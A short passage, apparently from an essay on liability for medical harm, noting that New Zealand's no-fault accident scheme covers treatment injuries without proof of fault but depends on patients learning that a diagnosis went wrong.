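New Zealand's public accident scheme comes closer to what Rathkopf and Heinrichs have in mind. It covers injuries caused by medical treatment without requiring patients to prove fault or a product defect. But patients can claim only after learning that something went wrong, which may never happen if the wrong diagnosis was plausible.
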